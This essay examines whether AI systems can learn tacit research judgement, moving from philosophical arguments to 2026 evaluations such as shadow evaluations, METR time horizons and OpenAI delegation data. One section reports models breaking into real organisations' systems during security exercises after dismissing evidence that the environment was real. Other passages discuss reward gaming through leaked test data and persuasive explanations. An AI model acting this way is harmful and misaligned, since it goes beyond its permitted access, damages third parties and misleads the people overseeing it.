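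Alan Turing had answered a similar argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed that nobody could write rules for every situation. A driver might have rules to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could turn on both lights at once. Stopping seems safest, but might cause difficulty later. Turing's opponents inferred that because people have no complete set of rules, they are not machines. He replied that they had confused rules of conduct, which a person can consult and obey, with laws of behaviour, which describe what a body does, such as squeaking when pinched. A person without a complete set of rules might still behave according to such laws.

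Turing added that we could never search long enough to be sure there were no such laws. Even simple ones can be very hard to find. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones.

This reply assumes that laws of some kind govern human judgement, and that a machine could follow them or get similar results another way. It shows only that the lack of written rules doesn't prove we can't build such a machine, not how to build one. Kurt Fenstermacher made the related point in a 2005 paper that people may be unable to state what they know even though a formal system could represent it. The paper's abstract appears in Meta-Guide's *Can artificial intelligence generate tacit knowledge?*

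### Learning without instructions

A very small program can show how a machine learns a skill that its makers can't describe. Suppose a laboratory's best reviewer can tell which experimental results to doubt but can't explain how. The program checks whether the gain was large and whether it also appeared on a second test. Each of these two clues has a weight, which starts at zero. The program adds the weights of the clues that are present and flags the result as doubtful if the total is above zero.

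The program adds 1 to the weight of each clue present when it misses a result that the reviewer doubts, and subtracts 1 when it flags a result that the reviewer trusts.

| Clues present | Reviewer | Program's total | New weights (large gain, second test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain | Doubts it | 0, no flag | 1, 0 |
| Large gain, second test | Trusts it | 1, flag | 0, −1 |
| Large gain | Doubts it | 0, no flag | 1, −1 |
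| Large gain, second test | Trusts it | 0, no flag | No change |

After three corrections, the program flags a large gain unless it also appeared on the second test. Neither the reviewer nor the programmer stated that rule. The programmer wrote only the method for correcting mistakes.

In this example the programmer chose the clues, and anyone can read the rule from the weights. A large neural network has billions of weights and forms its own clues from text or images, so its makers usually can't describe the skill beforehand or read it from the weights afterwards. Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and he expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it. An article in Communications of the ACM describes the history of AI as a move from tasks that people can explain to tasks they know how to do only tacitly. In perception,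 this change came once the internet supplied enough labelled examples.

Polanyi may therefore have been right about people, but his observation doesn't show that machines can't acquire the same skills. Lowney finds the same structure in people and machines. A neural network combines many inputs that mean little separately. Anyone who tries to describe what it does in rules has to keep adding exceptions, so building a machine with a tacit skill doesn't enable us to put that skill into words.

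Collins still defends a narrower limit, which concerns standards that a community sets. Lowney explains it with an example from martial arts. A fighter could win by hitting the opponent on the head with a baseball bat, but it wouldn't be a right move, because a community decides which moves are right. Researchers likewise decide together that a score from a leaked test doesn't count. Collins doesn't claim to have proved that machines can never learn such standards, and says that a machine could show it had learned them by passing a sufficiently demanding test of conversation.

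### Waiting for a science of the mind

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that nobody could write the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress.

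They were arguing against Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity by 2045. They accepted that one might happen eventually, so their argument is more about timing than possibility. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* observes that they gave too little evidence to judge their claims about the pace of research. Even if progress is slow, we can't tell whether researchers will reach a particular goal by a particular date unless we know how far away it is.

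Kurzweil replied in the same magazine, MIT Technology Review, that the goal was closer than they thought. After compression, the human genome holds about 50 million bytes of information, and Kurzweil attributed roughly half of that to the brain, which is less than the size of many computer programs. He argued that the brain has far more connections than the genome could list because it repeats the same patterns many times and then learns from experience.

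The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this kind of reasoning in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), arguing that the information in a seed does not limit the complexity of what grows from it, because later interactions add more. For example, we could not work out the minimum information needed to make all the software that runs on an Intel chip by counting the chip's transistors.

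Myers's objection refutes the claim that a small genome makes an adult brain easy to understand. It is weaker against the idea that a fairly small program could learn to be intelligent, since a machine can also take in information from its surroundings. But in his reply Kurzweil assumes that we can find a short program, which can be very hard because there are 2^200,000,000 different programs of 25 million bytes.

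If either of Chalmers's two arguments for human-level AI is right, we could build it without a science of judgement. The first is that engineers will eventually be able to emulate the brain. They could copy a brain without knowing how it judges, much as someone can photocopy a page in a language they can't read.

As Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relates, Allen and Greaves answered the emulation argument by pointing out that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight. Engineers also need to know how the parts work. For a brain, they would need to know how neurons behave. That is a serious practical obstacle, but such knowledge is different from a theory of good judgement. The emulation argument assumes that engineers can get this knowledge, scan a brain in enough detail, and simulate every process that matters. Chalmers accepts that the argument could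 fail if something non-mechanical affects what the brain does, though he sees little evidence for this.

The second argument is that evolution produced human judgement without understanding or foresight, so people should be able to do the same. This assumes that evolution worked by mechanical processes we can match, and that it did not depend on enormous luck or a history too long to reproduce. Luck is hard to rule out, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where evolution succeeded. The argument still refutes the claim that nothing can produce judgement without understanding it.

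So far, neither emulation nor simulated evolution has been the main source of progress. In a 2015 essay for Edge, Dennett attributed recent breakthroughs largely to researchers turning away from human thought processes and using computers to find patterns in huge amounts of data. The systems that now write most of Anthropic's code came from the same general approach, without the deep science of cognition that Allen and Greaves considered necessary. The remaining work might still require such a science, but that claim needs a separate argument.

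### Guessing at explanations

Larson's version concerns abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Suppose a model's physics score rises by 25 points. A researcher can deduce that the score would rise if the training data contained the test, but not that this is why it rose. The researcher might also infer by induction that new data has usually raised scores. To suspect a leak of the test, somebody has to think of that explanation and find it more plausible than the others. According to The Next Web (2021), Larson describes this as guessing from "a background of effectively infinite possibilities".

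Larson argues that no combination of deduction and induction will produce abduction. Mind Matters' *No AI Overlords?* (2021) quotes a sympathetic summary in which William Dembski says that abduction lacks an adequate computational form "for now", so this argument, too, is about timing.

A review from the Independent Institute complains that Larson uses "abduction" as a catch-all for human intelligence. The complaint matters because abduction in a narrow sense is less mysterious. The computer scientist William Rapaport (2023) notes in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that researchers have worked on abductive logic since at least the early 1990s. A program can compare possible explanations if somebody supplies them. Coming up with the right candidates is harder, and Larson is right that no accepted theory explains how people do it.

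But the missing theory doesn't prevent a machine from learning to guess at explanations. An ability can differ from the process that produced it. Evolution works by variation and selection, yet it produced people who can guess at explanations. Larson could object that a neural network can never do more than induction because it learns by induction, but the same distinction applies there. We need tests to find out whether training has produced machines that guess well enough.

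### Minds as complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons.

They distinguish logic systems, whose behaviour we can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems such as the brain. The parts of a complex system affect one another, its behaviour depends on context, and even its range of possible states changes over time. Computers can run only mathematical models, they argue, so faster computers won't help if nobody can construct an adequate model of the mind. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which restates the argument, calls this a claim about "the availability of models" and not about computing speed.

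The argument's central formal claim is that complex systems are not ergodic. In an ergodic process, watching one case for a long time gives the same averages as watching many cases at once. For example, a thousand tosses of one fair coin should give about the same share of heads as one toss each of a thousand fair coins. Conversations are not ergodic, because an early remark can change the meaning of everything that follows, and next year people will talk about things that nobody has mentioned yet. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no collection of past conversations is an adequate sample for training a machine.

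Learning from examples therefore doesn't answer them the way it answers Polanyi's version. In a podcast's *Show Notes for Episode 3*, Landgrebe accepts that language models learn surface patterns and produce persuasive language, but denies that they understand meaning in open contexts.

Rapaport, answering the book's first edition, notes that "cannot" in the argument could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no possible mathematics could. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim but mostly give evidence for the first. They compare their result to Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But they offer no comparable proof, and rely partly on the authority of physicists who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics could happen. Rapaport thinks people before Newton might have said the same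 about calculus.

Even if a perfect model is impossible, a machine may not need one. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't that reliable either. Rapaport argues that all thinking relies on partial models, because anyone who tried to take everything into account would never act. He quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." AI researchers mostly want to build the equivalent of Fredkin's aeroplane, not the simulated bird that Allen and Greaves were discussing.

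Landgrebe and Smith reply that an approximate model of a complex system is bound to fail because its results diverge exponentially from reality. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they had compared an emulated mind to a weather forecast. A forecast for a particular day next month is nearly worthless, but a simulation that has drifted far from the real weather can still produce realistic storms.

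Turing made a similar point about the differential analyser, a machine that calculated with continuous quantities. A digital computer could not predict the analyser's exact output. But if someone asked both machines for the value of π, the computer could choose between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities, and the two would be very hard to tell apart. Likewise, a machine that reviews experiments has to judge them well, but it doesn't have to predict what a particular researcher would think. This reply works only if small errors in a model usually lead to judgements that are still good enough, which may not be true in every field.

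Mark Bishop reaches a similar conclusion in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*. He argues that computation can't produce consciousness, understanding or mathematical insight, so a person working with an AI will always outperform that AI alone. If he is right, even a complete theory of judgement wouldn't let us program it. But a machine could lack consciousness and understanding and still make excellent decisions, and the claim about mathematical insight rests on an argument from Gödel's theorem that remains heavily disputed.

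### The problem of a training signal

A system that learns from examples doesn't need a definition of good judgement, but it does need a training signal, which is information about how well it has done. In evolution, survival provided that signal. When Turing compared the education of a machine with evolution, he gave the role of natural selection to the "judgment of the experimenter". The experimenter therefore has to recognise good judgement, even without being able to explain it.

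The obvious training signal is approval from expert reviewers. This teaches the system to make decisions that reviewers like, which are reliably good only if the reviewers can spot bad ones. An agent that gave a convincing explanation for a score inflated by leaked test data would earn the same reward as one that had made real progress.

Later results are harder to game, but they arrive slowly and cover only some findings. If a laboratory follows up 200 findings a year, the system gets only 200 results a year to learn from. The laboratory will mostly follow up findings it already believes, so the system will rarely learn about good ideas that everyone rejected. A third option is to train the system to copy the past decisions of excellent researchers. Their records show what they chose, but seldom what they noticed and dismissed, and a system that copies them too closely will also learn their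 mistakes.

Turing also saw that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments receives little information, limited by how many it is given. Ten thousand yes-or-no verdicts carry at most 10,000 bits, about as much as 200 words of ordinary computer text. He therefore proposed giving the machine instructions in a language as well.

Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell, so good researchers can't simply describe all of their judgement to a machine. The machine has to learn the rest from examples and verdicts. Language models reduce this problem by learning from an enormous amount of text first, so the verdicts only have to adjust abilities they already have. The problem remains, though, because somebody still has to give the right verdicts.

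### Good judgement and a convincing imitation

Our ignorance also makes judgement hard to measure. Suppose an agent reviews 300 experiments without a serious mistake. If those experiments are a fair sample of its future work, we can be about 95 per cent confident that it makes serious mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. If it makes 10,000 decisions a year, it could still make almost 100 serious mistakes a year.

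The assumption of a fair sample is the weakest part of this calculation. Landgrebe and Smith's point about ergodicity is a good reason to distrust a forecast of how well the machine will judge unfamiliar cases, though it does not show that a machine can't have good judgement. In AI research the cases keep changing, since each new generation of models removes some old problems and creates others.

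Ordinary tests can also miss weaknesses that no human would have. Bishop cites research by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who made a neural network misclassify images by altering them too slightly for people to notice. The same alterations could also cause errors in another network trained on different images. The networks had learned to sort normal pictures well without relying on quite the same features as people do.

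A theory of judgement might let us predict such failures. Engineers understand how steel and concrete behave, so they can calculate what load would break a bridge without having to break one. Without such a theory, developers have to find failures by testing, and they can test only for the failures they think of. Some failures appear only when systems interact. Bishop describes how two automatic sellers on Amazon kept raising their prices for an out-of-print book about flies in response to each other, until it cost more than $23 million.

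None of this prevents anyone from building a machine with good judgement. Doctors used ether as an anaesthetic long before anyone could explain how it worked, though they had to learn from experience how much was safe. A laboratory could likewise train an agent with excellent judgement without being able to prove it, or train one with poor judgement and mistake it for a good one. Dennett considered this kind of mistake the real danger, and worried that people would give "basically clueless machines" authority far beyond their competence.

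### When reliability decides what is possible

Sceptics can answer that when machines design machines, whether an intelligence explosion is possible depends partly on how reliable the machines are. Suppose each generation has a 2 per cent chance of accepting a serious flaw that no later generation finds. After 49 generations, there is only about a 37 per cent chance that none has accepted such a flaw. People could check each generation, but then the process would no longer run without them.

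Landgrebe and Smith would expect these failures to be common. They argue that a machine with an inadequate model of language will sooner or later make a mistake such as answering a cry for help with a routine question. Rapaport replies that people under pressure also respond badly. But a machine's copies and successors may all share its mistakes.

This is the best version of the sceptics' case, because it only requires judgement to be hard to build reliably enough, not impossible to build. Its weak point is the assumption that nobody finds the flaws later. Machines could notice some of them the way researchers notice a bad benchmark, when later work that relies on it fails. A flaw that makes machines worse at designing machines should eventually slow their progress, which would give them a reason to look for it. But a flaw in their goals might never slow them down, since they could keep getting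 better at pursuing the wrong goals.

Whether machines would keep improving machines depends on how often they make serious mistakes and how quickly they find them. Developers can estimate both rates for particular kinds of research without a theory of judgement, as long as someone can recognise the mistakes.

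## How well AI systems handle context and research judgement

In 2026 several groups began counting the mistakes AI systems make on real research, which doesn't require a theory of judgement. For most of the history of AI there was little evidence of this kind, so people argued from what the machines of the day could do, and both sides made bad forecasts as a result.

### Dreyfus's record

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the belief that an early success in AI is the first step on a path to full machine intelligence the "first step fallacy". Dreyfus applied the phrase to the singularity in a 2012 essay, arguing that someone who has climbed a hill can't assume that more climbing will lead to the sky.

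An early program's success does not prove that later ones will succeed at harder tasks. A program that stacks coloured blocks may be a step towards one that runs a household, or it may use methods that work only for blocks. It is also a mistake to infer from an early program's failure that later ones will fail, and Dreyfus's critics accused him of doing so.

Dreyfus set out his case in 1965, in a paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI to alchemy. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, replied from MIT that Dreyfus had conflated three claims: that computers have a limit somewhere, that progress in AI had stalled, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. Papert thought the first claim was useless unless somebody could say where the limit was. Some limits, such as being unable to draw a round square, apply to people as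 well as computers.

Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method would work. For example, Dreyfus assumed that a computer must find an item in a long list by checking every entry, and concluded that this would take too long. If the list is in alphabetical order, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the item, and repeat, which finds any one of a million names in about 20 steps. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the first decade of computing, without asking what a machine with a million times their capacity might do. This was a good question, since language models later learned to handle context partly by becoming vastly larger.

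Papert also warned that we can't use our impression of how we think to determine how a machine must work to get the same result. His distinction between human-like mechanism and human-like performance predates the present argument about language models by more than fifty years.

Dreyfus nevertheless did well as a forecaster. In *AI prediction case study 2*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh call several of the 1965 predictions astoundingly prescient and note that Dreyfus often had the right reasons, such as the importance of context. Dreyfus went wrong mainly by making the predictions too extreme. The table adds two later claims, about ping-pong and driving.

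| Dreyfus's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| The optimism of 1965 would fade | It did, more than once |
| Computers could not deal with ambiguous language | True for about fifty years, then false |
| Good chess programs were a long way off | One soon beat Dreyfus, but none beat a reigning world champion in a match until 1997 |
| A computer-controlled arm would be too slow for ping-pong | Robots now play against people |
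| Computers would never drive cars | They do |
| The limit of what digital computers could do might be near | It wasn't |

Papert had the better arguments, but Dreyfus's forecasts were more accurate for the next few decades. A reader of the case study attributed this to Dreyfus's habit of always predicting failure, which makes a forecaster right whenever progress is slow. Armstrong answered that Dreyfus had also explained why the programs of the time would fail. Both points seem fair. Dreyfus's record is a reason to take objections about context seriously, but it is a poor guide to when machines will overcome them.

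### Tests of context

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test made of sentences like Winograd's about the councilmen and the demonstrators. At a contest in 2016 the best program did little better than guessing. By 2019 language models were answering more than 90 per cent correctly, and the test was no longer much use.

Those scores are good evidence of one kind of interpretation, but much weaker evidence of the ability to judge relevance, because whoever wrote each sentence had already reduced the situation to a pronoun and two things it could refer to. Some of the sentences had also been online for years, so they might have been in a model's training data.

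Chollet, the critic of the intelligence explosion, created a series of tests meant to make that kind of preparation ineffective. The latest, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. This comes closer to testing whether a system can judge relevance and reframe a problem. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 did better once changes to two settings let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense its records when they grew too long. A low score may therefore partly reflect poor record-keeping rather than difficulty with novelty.

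Longer tasks give a system more chances to lose track of what matters. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recalls that the best model in January managed software tasks of about five hours. Cotra predicted that this would rise to about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate was already about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours, because METR had few very long tasks and had estimated, rather than measured, how long some of them would take people.

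In November METR published results from a new set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, 12 hours becomes 40 in a little over six months. The full title of METR's own report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

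An agent can't do a week's work without some sense of what is relevant, because it has to decide which error messages to investigate and which parts of a program to leave alone. But METR scores most of these tasks automatically, so the agent seldom has to judge whether a task makes sense.

In Radar Digital's *ShellBench* (2026), a test of 12 models over 53,100 runs, GPT-6 Astra came first, but even the best agents failed nearly four tasks in ten. Safety failures occurred in 15.7 per cent of attempts. This is only a rough measure of how well agents meet unwritten standards, because a safety failure might mean breaking an explicit rule or doing harm that nobody had thought to forbid. The agents were also inconsistent, which is more revealing, because a person who understands why a standard matters usually applies it the next time too. An agent that succeeds six times in ten would get three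 similar tasks right in a row only about a fifth of the time, if its failures were independent.

Few tests have an agent's work judged by people who apply their own standards and don't know they are part of an experiment. Kapoor and colleagues ran such a test for *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, in which an agent built an iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. Building and submitting the app itself cost about $25. The agent had evidently met Apple's requirements, written and unwritten. But the researchers' main worry was that stores might soon receive thousands of spam apps made this way, and an app can pass review even if nobody wants it.

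### When the simulation was real

In the most serious failures to read a situation, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic disclosed several of these incidents between July and September 2026. The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation, but a set-up mistake had given them access to the real internet. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real, but discounted it and carried on with the task.

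The models failed to reframe the task, although they understood the instructions and had not simply overlooked the relevant facts. The whole exercise rested on a false assumption, and evidence against it should have changed what they were doing, just as seeing a coffee cup jump into the air should make us suspect a mistake.

Developers test models in simulations all the time, so a model that believes it is in one will usually be right, and a person whose employer called something a drill might believe it too. But one of the two possible mistakes was much more harmful than the other. Suppose a model thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that a system is simulated. Stopping to ask would waste a few minutes if the system is fake, while carrying on would mean breaking into somebody's computers if it is real. A careful person would stop even if the chance that the system was real were much lower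 than one in twenty.

It is hard to tell how much the incidents reflect poor judgement and how much they reflect poor values. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, which suggests that they might have behaved badly even with a better estimate of the odds. There are also too few incidents to estimate how often models misread their surroundings, but they show that models capable of long and difficult technical work can hold on to a false premise despite evidence in front of them.

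### Tasks that researchers hand over

Inside AI companies, agents work on real tasks, and people decide whether they have finished them. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how often its agents complete research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

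*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, which could raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved. Suppose, for illustration, that agents always succeed at 70 per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of unusual ones. If the routine share of delegated tasks rises from one-fifth to three-fifths, the overall success rate rises from 22 to 46 per cent. Changes in delegation could also hide improvement, since people tend to give harder work to an assistant that has done well. Better agents probably explain much of the rise, given how fast the same models improved on METR's fixed tasks, but nobody can say how much.

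The differences between kinds of work are more surprising. Between August and mid-October the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. This is the opposite of what we might expect if agents did well whenever a computer could check the answer and badly whenever the work took judgement. A computer can check whether code runs fast enough, but monitoring a training run takes judgement to tell a harmless fluctuation from a real fault.

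One possible explanation is that training runs tend to go wrong in familiar ways, which an agent can learn from past examples, and that a false alarm does little harm. Serving code, by contrast, has to fit into a large existing system with many unwritten constraints. If this is right, how familiar a situation is may matter as much as whether a computer can check the result. Based on the figures, agents also seem able to judge relevance quite well in a narrow setting, though they are poor at it elsewhere.

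OpenAI's agents do little of the high-level planning in its research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how the company sorted its agents' work into six phases of research, from choosing directions to communicating findings. Use of agents grew across the phases between January and August, but they were still rarely used for high-level planning. This may be because agents plan badly, or because researchers like planning and keep it for themselves. In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated research "intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company as saying in November that humans are "still central to AI development".

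### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of research judgement so far, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They wanted to give agents a real research question with no score to improve. They would have learned little from submitting the resulting papers to a conference. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, it found that about half of the papers accepted by one committee would have been rejected by the other. A developer can also submit dozens of machine-written papers and mention only those accepted.

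Their alternative, called a shadow evaluation, starts with a good paper that its authors have not yet made public, so an agent can't find the results online or remember them from training. The agent gets the paper's main question but not its methods or results. The authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade what the agent produces.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when the data given to TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables, no longer resemble the data it is working from. A hospital might face this problem if a model set up with adults' records began to receive children's. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for chips, full web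 access, and an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper.

| Authors' grade | Personas | Table data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 (reject) | 1 out of 6 (strong reject) |

The agents handled the engineering well. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Here too, the agents understood the questions, and their first ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

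The agents went wrong in deciding what would count as an answer. Each tried its most ambitious idea on a small or artificial set of data and dropped it after a disappointing result. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and tried no others, although it had 110 hours left. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper reporting negative results. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called the inference "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the other, said that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one".

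The AI reviewer had noticed many of the same faults. Over some fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it told the second agent that six failed attempts did not prove that nothing would work, which was Nguyen's main complaint. But it listed the fatal flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. So the relevant fact was there in writing, and the agent that read it did not act as though it mattered more than the rest. (Since both papers were bad, we can't tell whether the reviewer recognises good work or simply rejects everything.)

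The agents also broke written standards. Both papers ran over the nine-page limit, which would have disqualified them before anyone read them. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running the model unspent, although they could check the balance at any time.

But neither agent behaved like the one that trained a model on leaked test questions. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to get a better grade. The agents were also reasonably good at doubting results, though bad at knowing what to do after a disappointing one. When a repeat of the experiments on a second model seemed to overturn one agent's negative finding, the agent was rightly suspicious, checked the statistics and found an error.

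The researchers also tried something close to recursive self-improvement on a small scale. After pilot runs failed, they asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the records and improve the agent's tools and instructions. It made sweeping changes based on a single case and replaced one rule with another without fixing the underlying faults. Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, which may partly explain these results.

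Two papers are a very small sample. If agents could produce an acceptable paper 30 per cent of the time, which was the collaborators' median guess beforehand, they would still fail twice in a row about half the time. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was near, as they point out. The agents also had to submit a paper and could not instead report that they had nothing worth publishing.

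The failures are more informative than the grades because they recurred. Another run on the second question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around it, also produced weak experiments and no new contribution. The new agent found real data to work with, which the first agent had mostly failed to do, but it spent its $3,000 in little more than two days. The researchers disagreed about whether the common cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into a conclusion. Of the four abilities, reframing was the clearest weakness, since an agent never started again from scratch even though it was able to and had the time and money.

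METR's November results suggest the same about newer models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. How bad this result is depends on how often the staff find one another's proposals useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that takes judgement but no invention.

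### Mathematics and the checkable answer

AI systems have done much better in mathematics. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946. By July, people working with Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Mathematical research is surely no easier than writing an acceptable conference paper, so why did AI succeed at one and fail at the other?

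The machines didn't need the taste to pick these problems, because generations of mathematicians had already decided that they were clear, important and worth years of effort. These successes are therefore almost no evidence about whether AI can choose a research problem. But human selection can't explain the contrast with the shadow evaluations, because people chose those questions too.

| Work | Who chose the question | How people judge the result | Outcome |
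|---|---|---|---|
| Famous conjectures | Mathematicians, long ago | Proof or counterexample | Several settled in 2026 |
| Shadow evaluations | The papers' authors | Experts' opinion of a whole study | Both rejected |
| New tests for METR | METR set the aim, the model chose the test | Staff opinion of usefulness | None useful |

The difference lies more in the standard for an answer. A proof either establishes the theorem or it doesn't, and mathematicians largely agree on which. Showing that six methods fail does not prove that every method fails, and in mathematics that gap would stop the agent. In the shadow evaluation, the agent could write a paper despite the gap. It had to decide for itself how much evidence would settle the question, and it judged this poorly.

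AI systems can also solve some problems whose answers a computer can't check. *Research Paper Summaries* (2026) reports that Google's agent Aletheia solved six of the ten research-level problems in the FirstProof challenge with no mathematical help from people, and independent mathematicians confirmed the solutions. It gave no answer to the other four, because its designers had built it to abstain when it wasn't confident. Abstaining, which the agents in the shadow evaluations couldn't do, took a modest form of research judgement, because Aletheia had to tell which of its own arguments to trust.

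Even in mathematics, agents don't always make this distinction well. In October OpenAI released a large batch of results from an internal model, many with versions that a computer can check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company revised fourteen manuscripts and withdrew three others the next day, after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that relied on it. A mistake like that can spread through a chain of results, as the leaked test would spread through a chain of models. Somebody found this one within a day, but a badly chosen experiment is much harder to catch that quickly.

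Mathematics is nevertheless strong evidence about one of the four abilities, judging relevance. Terence Tao remarked that the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is very quick to check but very unlikely to turn up by brute force. The system that found it must somehow have concentrated on promising possibilities and ignored an astronomical number of others. In this case, it judged relevance at least as well as the mathematicians who had worked on the problem. Fodor may be right that nobody can limit in advance which facts might matter, but a machine can evidently learn where to look without such a limit.

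The evidence that AI systems can reframe problems is weaker. A machine can disprove a conjecture without noticing that the question was the wrong one to ask, because asking whether a conjecture is true or false already allows for both answers. The disproof does turn the problem around in a sense, since a mathematician who has spent years trying to prove the conjecture may find it hard to consider that it is false.

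Liu and colleagues' survey of self-improving systems helps to explain the pattern. They report that models can make their work worse when they try to correct it without outside evidence, but can improve it when they have reliable information about where the errors are. Proofs and programs provide plenty of that information. The survey also describes systems that set their own exercises. Absolute Zero invents reasoning tasks and checks them by running code, and in R-Zero one model learns to pose problems while a second learns to solve them. But choosing a good exercise is easier than choosing a good research question, because an exercise only needs to improve the solver.

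Much of AI research is more like these exercises than the shadow evaluations. People have already chosen the question, such as whether a model trains faster, and the answer can be checked. Answering thousands of such questions can produce better models. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research. If most progress comes from steady improvement on agreed measures, the agents' failures matter less for an explosion than they appear to.

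### Whether research taste is catching up

The gap is closing quickly on well-defined work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at nearly twice the historical rate, probably because of help from AI, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Assuming that research taste must improve at the same pace would be a first step fallacy, but we shouldn't rule it out either. Taste is harder to track because no group has yet published results from the same test of it for several generations of models.

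The best hint of a change comes from OpenAI's own researchers. The Rundown AI reports that those interviewed for the November study still criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from the work on GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

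This report comes from people whose company sells the agents, and "helped to generate" could mean anything from supplying a decisive idea to listing useful suggestions. Someone still had to recognise which insights were worth following. Most of the evidence still suggests that AI is better at producing ideas than at choosing between them. In the shadow evaluations, the agents began with sensible hypotheses but went wrong when they had to weigh the results. OpenAI's researchers nevertheless value the agents highly as workers. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep using the agents for three months.

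The shadow evaluations also show small signs of progress. The models wrote much worse papers in pilot runs with extended reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better at choosing data. The main failures remained even with extended reasoning on and with GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test on more papers with stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. The companies have released even newer models since the first runs.

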